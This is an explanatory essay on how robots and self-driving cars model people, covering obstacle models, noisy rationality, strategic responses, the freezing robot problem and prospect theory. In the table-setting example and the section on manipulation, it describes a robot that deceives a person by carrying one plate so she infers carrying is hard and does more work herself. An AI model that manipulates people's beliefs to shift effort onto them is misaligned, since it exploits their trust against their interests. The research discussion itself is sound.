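# Modelling people as strategic agents rather than random noise in AI systems that act around them

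## What it means for a machine to model a person

A human model is the rule a machine uses to predict what a person will do. The results of actions by warehouse robots, self-driving cars, recommender systems and language assistants depend partly on what people do next, so each of these systems has some kind of human model, even if its designers never wrote one down. Much of the mathematics comes from research on driving, where the machine must commit to a prediction within moments and a bad prediction can cause a crash.

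A self-driving car is in a lane that is about to end. A driver in the next lane is a little way back, and the gap ahead of her is just big enough for the car. If the car's software predicts that she will hold her speed whatever happens, the gap will close, so the sensible plan is to slow down and merge behind her. If, in the same situation, it predicts that she will brake once the car starts to move over, merging ahead of her becomes sensible too. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built their method on this contrast in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They point out that a car's actions change what other drivers do "whether the car is aware of it or not".

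Companies face the same choice. Waymo's driverless cars used to be deferential, letting the other vehicle go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time. The company has since made them "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic, as the reporter Katherine Bindley explains in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Assertive driving works only if other people give way, so the change is partly a bet on how they will respond.

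### The interaction game

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the general form of the problem. It is a game in the economist's sense, a situation in which each party's result depends on what both of them do. The players are a robot, R, and a human, H. They share a state x, which has three parts:

x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)

For the merge, x_W covers the lane markings and the rest of the traffic, x_R is the position and speed of the self-driving car, and x_H is the position and speed of the human driver's car. At each time step the robot takes an action u_R and the human takes an action u_H (steering, accelerating, braking), and together these actions produce the next state.

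Each player also has a reward function, a formula that scores every step for that player:

r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) and r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H)

Both actions appear in both formulas, because the driver's braking matters to the car and the car's swerving matters to the driver. The designer chooses what to include in the car's formula. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention fuel, comfort, courtesy, time and safety, and note that a designer may subtract points for forcing other vehicles to manoeuvre abruptly. The symbol θ stands for whatever makes one player's reward differ from another's, such as how much this driver minds being late. Neither player necessarily knows the other's θ.

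The horizon, T, is the number of future steps a player considers. A player with horizon T tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over those steps, which Dragan writes as R_R for the robot and R_H for the human. If a move's only benefit comes from how a person reacts to it five steps later, a machine with a horizon of two steps has no reason to make it.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the player might face. The human model is the machine's estimate of the person's policy.

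Two more terms are easiest to explain with a numerical example. The numbers below are invented, and the example reduces the merge to one decision for each side.

| | Driver keeps her speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges ahead** | car −100, driver −100 | car 3, driver 1 |
| **Car waits** | car 1, driver 3 | car 0, driver 0 |

A player's best response is the action that serves her best given the other player's action. If the car merges, the driver's best response is to brake, since a payoff of 1 is better than −100. If the car waits, her best response is to keep her speed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which everyone is making a best response, so no player gains by changing only their own action. This table has two equilibria, one in which the car merges and the driver brakes, and one in which the car waits and the driver keeps her speed.

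### Why machines do not simply solve the game

The obvious course would be to compute an equilibrium and let the machine play its part in it. Dragan gives three reasons against this.

One difficulty with modelling people as strategic agents is that the computation is intractable. An exact method has to work through every joint state of the two players, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe them. Suppose four numbers describe each car (two for position, one each for heading and speed) and each number can take twenty values. Two cars then have 20^8 joint states, about 26 billion, before counting their possible actions. Fisac and colleagues reduced the computation by solving a simplified game over a few seconds and using detailed physics only for a horizon of less than one second. Newer solvers have reduced the difficulty further.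 *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces equilibrium strategies in real time, though it still considers the amount of computation significant when there are many agents and a long horizon.

Dragan's next objection, which faster computers would not resolve, is that the game has many equilibria when the two rewards differ. Even a machine that had found them all would not know which one the person was playing. In Rahmani and colleagues' driving example, "I yield, you go" and "you yield, I go" can both be equilibria, and choosing between them takes something from outside the game, such as a convention or a rule of precedence. If the car plays its half of one equilibrium and the driver plays her half of the other, they either crash or both sit waiting. Losey and Sadigh (2019),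 in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, avoid the problem by assuming that both sides settle on the same equilibrium, which simplifies the mathematics but does not help a car at a junction. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) describes an experiment on how people deal with the problem. Nine pairs of people drove towards a symmetric merge, on courses that would end in a collision if neither changed speed. The layout gave neither driver priority, so each pair had to work out who went first.

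People do not make everyday decisions by solving games. They look a short way ahead and do what seems good enough. In Dragan's example, somebody picks up a mug with the most comfortable grip and then has to grip it again to put it on a shelf. Rahmani and colleagues consider this mismatch the most serious weakness of game-theoretic driving models, since even versions that allow for limited reasoning may miss distraction, confusion and rule-breaking.

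So designers approximate, and a crude approximation can work well if the machine keeps correcting it. In one study that Dragan summarises, 234 people recruited online solved route-planning puzzles with a simulated robot. The robot falsely modelled each person as a perfect collaborator who would follow the jointly optimal plan. When the robot stuck to its original plan, the false model did harm. When it recomputed the plan after every move the person made, the teams finished significantly faster. Replanning suits a puzzle, where a wrong prediction wastes a few seconds, but it is less reassuring on a motorway, where a single wrong prediction could cause a fatal crash.

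### Two senses of "stochastic"

People are not perfectly predictable, so nearly every serious model of them is stochastic, meaning that it assigns probabilities to their possible actions. In some of these models, the person's behaviour does not depend on what the machine does next, and the machine predicts P(u_H | x), the probability of the human's action u_H given the state x. In others, the person responds to the machine with some randomness, and the machine predicts P(u_H | x, u_R), which also conditions on its own action u_R.

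With the rewards in the table, the car's choice depends on how its planner models the driver. Suppose the planner assigns a 90% chance to the driver keeping her speed, whatever the car does. Merging then has an expected reward of 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 3 = −89.7 and waiting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the car waits. Suppose instead that the planner assigns a 99% chance to her braking if the car merges, and a 99% chance to her keeping her speed if the car waits. Merging then has an expected reward of 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (−100) = 1.97 and waiting has 0.99, so the car merges.

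A driver who appears to hold her speed whatever other cars do may well be one who responds to them. If one car in ten merges ahead of a responsive driver and the other nine wait, she keeps her speed about 89% of the time overall. An engineer who recorded only how often she braked would conclude that she nearly always holds her speed, and would build a planner that always waits. The 89% figure is correct, but it is an average over everything the cars around her did, and the planner needs to know what she does when its own car merges.

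Researchers call the average a passive or marginal prediction, and the other kind a conditional prediction. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) measures influence by the gap between the two, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard score for how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they are identical. For the driver above, the divergence is about 2.1 if the car merges and 0.08 if it waits (using natural logarithms). Merging changes her behaviour a great deal, but waiting hardly changes it because most cars she meets wait anyway.

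*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) suggests that a car can use a conditional model to simulate several of its own plans and pick the one with the best predicted responses. A change of plan need not alter every prediction. In the paper's demonstration, changing one vehicle's planned path left the predictions for most of the others largely unchanged.

The conditional probabilities come from recordings of ordinary traffic, which Rahmani and colleagues warn do not establish how people would respond to something the car did not do. For example, human drivers may mostly merge when the person behind has already begun to slow down. A model trained on their behaviour would learn that merging goes together with braking, and a car that relied on it might merge in front of someone who had no intention of braking.

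A model can therefore have randomness without responsiveness, or the reverse. The noisily rational model, in which better options are exponentially more likely but any option can occur, is the standard way to describe an imperfect chooser. Its usual formula leaves out the machine. Dragan's *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* labels the formula "missing the future robot actions" and then adds them.

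### Responsive and strategic people

A responsive person only reacts to what the machine is doing now, while a strategic person also considers how the machine will react to her and acts to change its beliefs or behaviour.

In the merge, a responsive driver brakes when she sees the car moving over. A strategic driver who has learned that such cars give way to determined drivers can speed up before the car starts to move, closing the gap. In terms of the table, she chooses her column first and leaves the car to make its best response. Fisac and colleagues criticise earlier planners, including ones that some of them helped to design, for leaving this out. Those planners treat the human as a pure follower who takes the car's future path as settled and fits her own around it. To do that, she would have to see or exactly predict the car's path, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short horizon.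 A car using such a planner can drive too aggressively because its model leaves out drivers who would resist.

Strategic behaviour need not be hostile. Dragan observes that people who know a robot is learning from them stop doing the task normally and start to teach, simplifying and exaggerating as a gymnastics coach does. A machine that treats this teaching as ordinary behaviour will draw the wrong conclusions from it.

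Losey and Sadigh give a small example where the distinction changes what the machine does. A robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates a round, but they cannot both carry plates at the same time. Each wants plates on the table but would rather the other carried them. If the person knows how little effort carrying costs the robot, the robot brings all four plates, scoring 2.4 to the person's 4. If she does not know this, and trusts that the robot's actions are not meant to influence her, the robot brings one plate and stops. She infers that carrying must be hard for it and brings two herself. The table ends up one plate short, the robot's score rises to 2.8 and hers falls to 2.

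A more wary person considers that the robot may be choosing its actions with her beliefs in mind. If she was already fairly confident that carrying plates takes it little effort, seeing it bring only one does not change her mind, and the robot's best plan is once again to bring all four. If she started with no idea how much effort it takes, the trick still works on her, so reasoning about the robot protects her only when she also knows something about it.

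### Four positions, three disputes

The two distinctions give four positions on how a machine should model people. The simplest treats people as moving obstacles. The machine predicts their paths and keeps clear, and its predictions don't depend on what it does next. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, calls this the common assumption in the autonomous driving industry. The second treats people as noisy choosers, who have goals and usually take the better option. The third treats them as agents who respond to what the machine does. This is often modelled as a leader-follower game, in which the machine commits to an action and the person chooses the best response. The fourth and most demanding position holds that people reason about the machine itself, form beliefs about its goals, and act on those beliefs.

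Whether people adapt is partly a factual question, in both the short and long term. A driver may brake for a merging car today, then learn over a month of meeting such cars that she does not need to.

Safety is harder to settle, because one side can be accused of recklessness and the other of paralysis. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) grant that treating human drivers as obstacles is physically safe, but object that it makes a car defensive and hard for other drivers to read. However, a car that counts on people to respond needs an accurate model of them. With the numbers in the table, merging stops being worthwhile once the chance that the driver brakes falls below about 98%, and few models of people are accurate to within a percentage point or two.

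The dispute over manipulation arises because a machine can use a model of how people respond to change what they do. A machine that models people as obstacles still influences them, but it cannot plan to, because it predicts that its actions won't affect their behaviour. If its model includes their responses, it can plan to make the driver brake. If it also models their beliefs, it can find the plan with the single plate.

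## People as moving obstacles

Robots have worked among the public since the 1990s, when one called RHINO guided visitors around a museum in Bonn. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), in nearly every study of robots around people before 2010, the robot first predicted where people would go and then planned a route that avoided them.

### Predict, then plan

The machine measures where a person is and how fast she is moving, then predicts where she will go. The simplest prediction is that she will keep moving at the same velocity. Better ones use a map, a guess at her destination, or a neural network trained on recordings of other people.

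No prediction is exact, so the machine also needs to know how wrong it might be. A standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which describes the person by a best estimate of her position and velocity, x̂, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how far off the estimate is likely to be and in which directions. Each step into the future updates both:

x̂ → A x̂

Σ → A Σ Aᵀ + W

The matrix A moves her predicted position forward one step at constant velocity, and W is the uncertainty added because she might turn or change speed. Without new measurements, the uncertainty keeps growing. Suppose the estimate of her sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. Four seconds ahead, that error alone makes the band with a 95% chance of containing her nearly five metres wide, wider than most corridors.

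The planner then looks for the most efficient route that keeps the risk of a collision below some limit. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues set this limit at 1% in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). The machine follows the start of the route, takes new measurements and replans.

What makes this an obstacle model is an assumption of independence. Write x_H^(t+1:T) for the person's path from the next step to the horizon, x^(0:t) for everything that has happened so far, and u_R^(t:T) for the actions the machine is considering. The assumption is that

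P(x_H^(t+1:T) | x^(0:t), u_R^(t:T)) = P(x_H^(t+1:T) | x^(0:t))

The history can include the machine's own past movements, so a car that replans will detect that a driver has already braked for it. But the car cannot compare how she would respond to two plans it has not yet tried.

### The case for it

Modelling people as moving obstacles does not require them to cooperate. Fisac and colleagues had a small quadcopter cross a room where someone was walking. They assumed that she expected it to avoid her, so it had to do all the avoiding. Her stepping aside would make the flight easier, but the quadcopter's plan does not depend on it. The same plan works for someone who is looking at her phone and has not noticed the quadcopter.

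Treating people as moving obstacles also allows worst-case guarantees based on reachable sets. A person's reachable set at a given time is every state she could physically reach by then. If she can move at up to two metres per second in any direction, her reachable set after one second is a disc two metres in radius, and after three seconds the radius is six metres. Even without a model of what she wants, a machine whose body stays outside the disc at every moment cannot hit her whatever she does, provided she can't move faster than assumed.

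A disc of six metres' radius covers most rooms, which leaves the robot little space to move. One way to shrink the disc is to look ahead only for the time the robot needs to stop. A robot that can halt in half a second has to keep clear of a disc only one metre in radius, if its designers accept that somebody may still walk into it once it has halted.

Fisac and colleagues used worst-case analysis for the quadcopter and probabilities for the person. They calculated a box around the quadcopter's planned position that the quadcopter would never leave, and counted any overlap between the person and the box as a possible collision. The quadcopter is therefore guaranteed to stay close to its plan, but whether the plan avoids the person depends on how accurate the predictions about the person are. They also approximated the risk of a whole route by the risk at its most dangerous moment, which they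 concede is optimistic, and relied on constant replanning to compensate.

Separating prediction from planning is also practical. An engineer can film a busy room, train a predictor on the paths people took, and test it on other recordings before anyone has built a planner. *CoPlanner* (2025) proposes a more integrated method but acknowledges that the separation simplifies the engineering. Rahmani and colleagues warn that recordings are a weaker check on predictions of how people would respond to the system.

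Finally, a machine that uses this model cannot plan to change what people do, because the effect a plan would have on their behavior cannot raise the plan's score.

### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, the regions of uncertainty around different people start to overlap. Once the scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this failure in *Unfreezing the Robot* and called it the freezing robot problem.

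The natural remedy is to predict each person more precisely, and much of the research before and after 2010 tried to do that. It helps in a sparse crowd. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives a proof that it cannot work in general. Let f_R be the robot's path, f_1 to f_n the paths of n people, and z the observations so far. The planner picks the f_R that minimises the expected cost

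J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df

where c adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. Now suppose the predictions are perfect. All the probability falls on the people's true paths, z̄_1 to z̄_n, and the integral collapses to

J(f_R) = c(f_R, z̄_1, …, z̄_n)

The people's paths are now fixed lines across a floor of fixed size. As more people join, their paths take up more of the floor, and even the robot's best remaining route becomes a long detour or runs into somebody. The penalty for that route rises without limit as the number of people grows. Ordinary, imperfect prediction spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor, so it can only make the robot's best route worse.

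This can happen even when a crowd is not dense. When a few people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, an exact prediction of each path shows no gap between them, so the robot has to go around. In Trautman's recordings of pedestrians, a group like this sees a person coming the other way and opens up to let her through.

Even a perfect prediction could omit the gap, because the gap opens only if the robot keeps coming. If the robot stops, the group has no reason to part, and the prediction of no gap comes true.

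The proof shows that an obstacle model fails above some density of people, but it doesn't give that density. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues investigated this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where their robot had to cross six metres of floor between food and drink stations. Patrons barely noticed its original low body, so the team added a human-sized torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The robot completed 488 runs under several planners over about three months. A planner that assumed people would not cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that expected people to help make room. A simpler planner, which reacted to people without predicting cooperation, failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

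These results cast doubt on whether treating people as obstacles is physically safe, which even the model's critics tend to grant. Evasive manoeuvres carry their own risks. In one run that Trautman describes, the robot swung so wide to avoid the crowd that it hit a wall, while the patrons were passing between one another. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved, but the team kept conditions as similar as they could for every planner.

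Stopping can also make things worse. According to Caltech's account of the work, passers-by mostly ignored a robot that moved with purpose, but when it paused, people gathered around it and it could not start moving again.

Robots can freeze less often without any model of cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths, marks out the zone in which the robot is likely to freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around that zone in advance. Combined with a learned method for avoiding collisions, it cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. This result is compatible with Trautman's proof, because a robot can steer around a dense group of people only while there is a way around.

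### Stuck at a four-way stop

The best-known case on the road is a 2009 test, reported in the New York Times (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015), in which one of Google's self-driving cars could not get through a four-way stop. The car was waiting for the human drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward.

By the time the story came out, Google was already changing its cars. Fortune (2015) reported that Chris Urmson, who led the project, had said they were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had run into the back of Google's cars in 12 of 16 minor accidents, and Fortune suggested that overcautious driving might be to blame. Google rejected this explanation, but its engineers had programmed the cars to inch forward at four-way stops to signal that they were going next, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They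 Obey Laws* (2015). Dmitri Dolgov, the programme's principal engineer, described driving as "a social game".

Journalists blamed the cars' strict obedience to traffic law, which is not quite the same fault as modelling people as obstacles. A car could obey every traffic law and still predict that other drivers will yield when it edges out. But Dragan lists getting stuck at four-way stops and never managing to merge on a highway as typical results of treating people like obstacles. In both situations, the car waits for other drivers to make an opening, which they will do only if it starts to move.

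Sadigh objects to modelling people as obstacles because people, unlike obstacles, reason about the robot and make decisions in light of what it does. She adds that they may behave in new ways once autonomous machines are around them, which a predictor trained on old recordings would miss. Some may learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way. A defender of the obstacle model can accept all this and reply that an inaccurate model can still be cautious. But that caution is also what kept the car from leaving the junction.

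### Predictions that widen and narrow

A better response is to vary the amount of caution. Fisac, Dragan and colleagues still assumed that the person does not react to the machine, but they had the quadcopter track how well its predictions had been working.

Fisac and colleagues assume that a person is heading for some goal and usually takes the more direct way there. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly she favours the direct way. When β is high, the model predicts a narrow path straight to the goal. When β is zero, it treats every direction as equally likely. Researchers normally read β as a fact about the person, but Fisac and colleagues read it as confidence in the model. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the quadcopter cannot see is behaving sensibly, but the model predicts her path poorly because it doesn't include the spill.

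The quadcopter keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every movement the person makes, u_H, using Bayes' rule:

new b(β) ∝ P(u_H | x_H; β) × b(β)

An invented example shows how fast the predictions change. Suppose there are two settings and five directions in which the person could step. The confident setting gives a 90% chance to a step towards the goal and 2.5% to each of the other directions, while the unconfident setting gives 20% to each of the five. If the two settings start out equally likely, the chance of a step towards the goal is 55%. If she then steps sideways, the probability of the confident setting falls from 50% to 11%, and the predicted chance that her next step will be towards the goal falls to 28%. The region the quadcopter has to avoid widens at once. If she goes back to walking straight, it narrows again, helped by a rule that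 gradually discounts old observations.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive version with two whose confidence was fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that was missing from the quadcopter's model, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from them than either fixed version and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that was also missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

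So the method deals well with a model that is wrong about where somebody is going, but it does not prevent freezing. Higher confidence can at most produce a perfect prediction of each person, which Trautman's proof shows is not enough to prevent freezing, and lower confidence blocks off more of the floor. The experiment also could not show whether people react to the quadcopter, because it used recorded walks, which could not change in response.

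The method could even mistake cooperation for a failure of its model. If a driver slows down to let a car in when the car's model predicted she would hold her speed, the car will lower its confidence in the model and become more hesitant. One way around this would be to apply the same confidence measure to a model that includes her responses to the car. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues work on the original idea and aims to make the calculation faster.

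### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Predicting people's movements first and planning second is still common. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls this the traditional arrangement and describes growing efforts to replace it. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) lists deadlock in dense merges, unprotected left turns and narrow passages among this approach's failings.

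The old approach has been hard to beat on benchmarks, though. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested several planners in nuPlan, which scores planners out of 100 in simulations built from recordings of real driving. One of the simplest, PDM-Closed, assumes that other road users will hold their current velocity and picks the best of 15 ways of following its own lane. It scored 92 on ordinary scenes, while DTPP, a more elaborate planner that predicts how others will respond to its own plans, scored 68. Giving DTPP perfect knowledge of what the other road users would do lowered its score to 64. PDM-Closed scored only 42 on a harder set of scenes because it had too few good options to choose from, and adding candidate routes in neighbouring lanes raised its score to 64.

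A year later, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, observed that the strongest nuPlan planners that reason about other road users still did so with constant-velocity forecasts. Their own planner predicts a separate response to each of five candidate manoeuvres. They then swapped in other kinds of prediction and left the rest of the planner alone, which isolates what the obstacle assumption costs:

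| Prediction used | Difficult mixed scenes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the car's plan | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Learned, ignores the car's plan | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Constant velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Ignoring the car's own plan did not lower the score on the mixed scenes, but lowered it by about four points on lane changes. For the learned predictor, that drop came from slower progress. The car caused no collisions in the lane-change scenes with any of the three. There were only 30 of those scenes, so the small difference between the bottom two rows means little.

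The simulated traffic limits what we can learn about people from these scores. Most of the other vehicles in nuPlan follow a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and the pedestrians replay their recorded movements. Drivers who follow such a rule will never open a gap for a car that is waiting to merge or close one to keep it out, so it is hard to know which way this biases the comparison.

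## People as imperfect, noisy choosers

The noisily rational model grew out of Duncan Luce's 1959 book on individual choice. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter used the model to predict where people would walk.

### The formula

Suppose a person has several actions open to her, and action a would bring her a reward R(a). The model gives that action the probability

P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(a′))

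where the sum runs over all her possible actions. The odds between any two actions depend only on the difference in reward:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β (R(a) − R(b)))

If one of two actions, a, is better by one unit, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. As β grows, she comes closer to always taking the best option. The formula also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, which seems true of people.

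β has no natural scale. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so a value of β means nothing until someone fixes the units of reward. A single β also has to serve for every decision. In the merging example, a driver who fails to brake for a merging car loses 101 points, and one who brakes needlessly for a waiting car loses 3. A β of about 0.04 gives a 98% chance that she brakes in the first case, but only a 53% chance that she keeps her speed in the second, as if she hardly cared. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary with the situation, which would fix this at the cost of having more to learn.

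### From behaviour back to goals

The formula predicts actions from rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning runs it the other way, inferring what a person wants from what she does. With Bayes' rule,

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R; β) × P(R)

so a reward function gains credibility when it makes the observed action likely.

Suppose a robot is watching a woman cross a lobby with a café on the left and a lift on the right. Each step has a reward of 1 if it takes her towards her goal and 0 if it takes her away, and β is 1. She steps left 73% of the time if she wants the café and 27% of the time if she wants the lift. Starting from even odds, the robot is 95% confident that she wants the café after three steps to the left. If she then steps right, perhaps to let somebody past, its confidence falls to 88%. A robot that assumed perfect rationality could not explain her path with either goal, because the first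 three steps would rule out the lift and the fourth would rule out the café.

According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the first algorithms, from 2000 and 2004, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but the noisily rational version has mostly replaced them since 2008. Designers often prefer inferring a reward function to copying people's actions directly, because a copy inherits their mistakes and may be useless in a new environment, whereas a reward function is usually more compact and still applies there.

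Even critics of the noisily rational model acknowledge its practical advantages. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that imitating people requires collecting and cleaning data, which takes a long time. A designer who uses the model can often write down most of the reward function in advance, or learn it from a few examples. A robot can then help someone reach an unknown goal using only what it observes during that task.

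### A sure $100 or a likely $130

The model's weakness shows up when people prefer the worse option. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. People tend to take the certain $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. If reward is simply the number of dollars, the model gives the safe option a probability of

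P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(4β))

The probability of choosing the safe option is 50% when β is zero, 40% when β is 0.1 and 12% when β is 0.5. No positive β makes the safe option the majority choice. Stanford AI Lab points out in its account of the same research that, more generally, no setting of β makes a suboptimal action the most likely one.

A defender of the model could reply that dollars are the wrong measure of reward, since a second $100 is worth less to most people than the first. If reward is dollars raised to a power α, the formula holds when α is below about 0.85, but only because the safe option then has the higher expected reward.

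Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, distorts the probabilities as well. Its value function is

v(R) = R^α for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^η for losses

and its weighting function for the probability of a gain is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated α and η at 0.88, λ at 2.25 and γ at 0.61. With these numbers a loss of $100 weighs more than twice as much as a gain of $100, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and an 80% chance counts as about 61%. The two options then compare as follows:

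| | Certain $100 | 80% chance of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Average dollars | 100 | 104 |
| With the value function only | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| With value and weighting functions | 57.5 | 44.0 |

The value function nearly closes the gap, and the weighting function reverses it. Kwon and colleagues put the distorted values into the same exponential formula, so the risk-aware person in their model still chooses noisily. With β at 0.1, she takes the certain $100 about 79% of the time.

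### Robots that allow for caution

Kwon and colleagues first tested the two models on a driving decision. They asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a late fee. The researchers varied the chance of the light turning red (95% or 5%), what people knew about that chance, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of red was 5% and accelerating would cost less on average.

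The two models matched people's choices equally well when the risk was high, but the risk-aware model did much better when the risk was low. However, the researchers scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to, which favours the model with more parameters. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials, so the noisily rational model goes wrong mainly when the options are close in value.

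The test with a real robot is better evidence. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The other earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Stanford AI Lab reports that people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time in preliminary studies. A noisily rational model can predict at most 50%, because the stable tower is worth less on average.

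Ten people from Stanford then practised with the arm and built one tower with each version of it. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that the person would build the other tower, reached for the cup the person wanted, and had to change its plan. People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated this robot as more efficient, but only marginally preferred working with it.

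The study was small and covered a single decision, and the robot knew all the payoffs and probabilities. It's also not clear that the people were making a mistake. They gave up one point on average to avoid an 80% chance of watching their tower fall, and someone who cared about more than points might well do the same.

### Errors that repeat

Prospect theory describes a bias that many people share. Individuals also have their own habits, which the noisily rational model treats as new random noise in each choice.

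In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken A four days in a row. Under the usual model, her next action depends only on her present situation, so the model still predicts B for the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of separate choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

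Here π is a policy and J(π) is its average total reward. Policies with higher reward start out more likely, but each observed action shifts probability towards the policies that would have produced it.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, there are only two routes, A and B, and the usual model gives A a 27% chance every day, whatever the person has done before. Suppose instead that she has a 27% chance of being a habitual A-walker and a 73% chance of being a habitual B-walker, and that either kind departs from habit one day in ten. The predicted chance of A then starts at 32%, rises to 71% after one day on A, and reaches 90% after four days in a row.

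There are far too many real policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a situation and a string of random numbers and returns action probabilities, so each string represents a different policy. The training rewarded policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. To predict a person's actions, the system works out which strings fit what she has done so far.

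As Laidlaw and Dragan state, the commuting example assumes that the machine is given the commuter's reward function and cannot revise it. If it could, it might infer that she likes route A, perhaps because of the trees along it. Four days of walking do not distinguish a habit from a preference, and observing more days would not help.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate biases from preferences

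Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all her biases and turns her wants into behaviour. Her behaviour is the policy π = p(R). They then assume the machine already has a perfect model of π, so watching her for longer would add no information.

Many pairs of planner and reward function produce exactly the same behaviour. A person might be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, to do precisely what she does. She might be perfectly irrational, always choosing what she likes least, and want the opposite of what she does. Or she might want nothing and have a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Any reward function fits her behaviour, given a suitable planner. So whatever a machine does on her behalf, some reward function consistent with all her past behaviour makes the machine's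 shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of ambiguity, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any of these pairs yields π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three absurd pairs are close to that minimum because they take only a line or two of code to build from π. A sensible account has to include much more, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Simplicity does not even distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

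The proof covers only the absurd explanations, and it assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanations are longer, and support this by noting that cultures differ over what counts as rational and that people change their minds about it.

Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that people could not have learned these beliefs from behaviour alone. A machine also needs some of these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions. The noisily rational model assumes that mistakes are random. Kwon and colleagues assume that people want points and misjudge them in the way prospect theory describes. Other researchers assume a particular bias, such as putting too little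 weight on the future, and infer its strength together with the person's preferences.

Assumptions like these are easy to defend when people are playing a game with a score, but less so when they are walking to work, because their goals are much harder to identify.

### Cooking with a partner who is not optimal

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test how much a machine's model of people matters. Two cooks share a small kitchen and serve as many soups as they can. For each one, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points.

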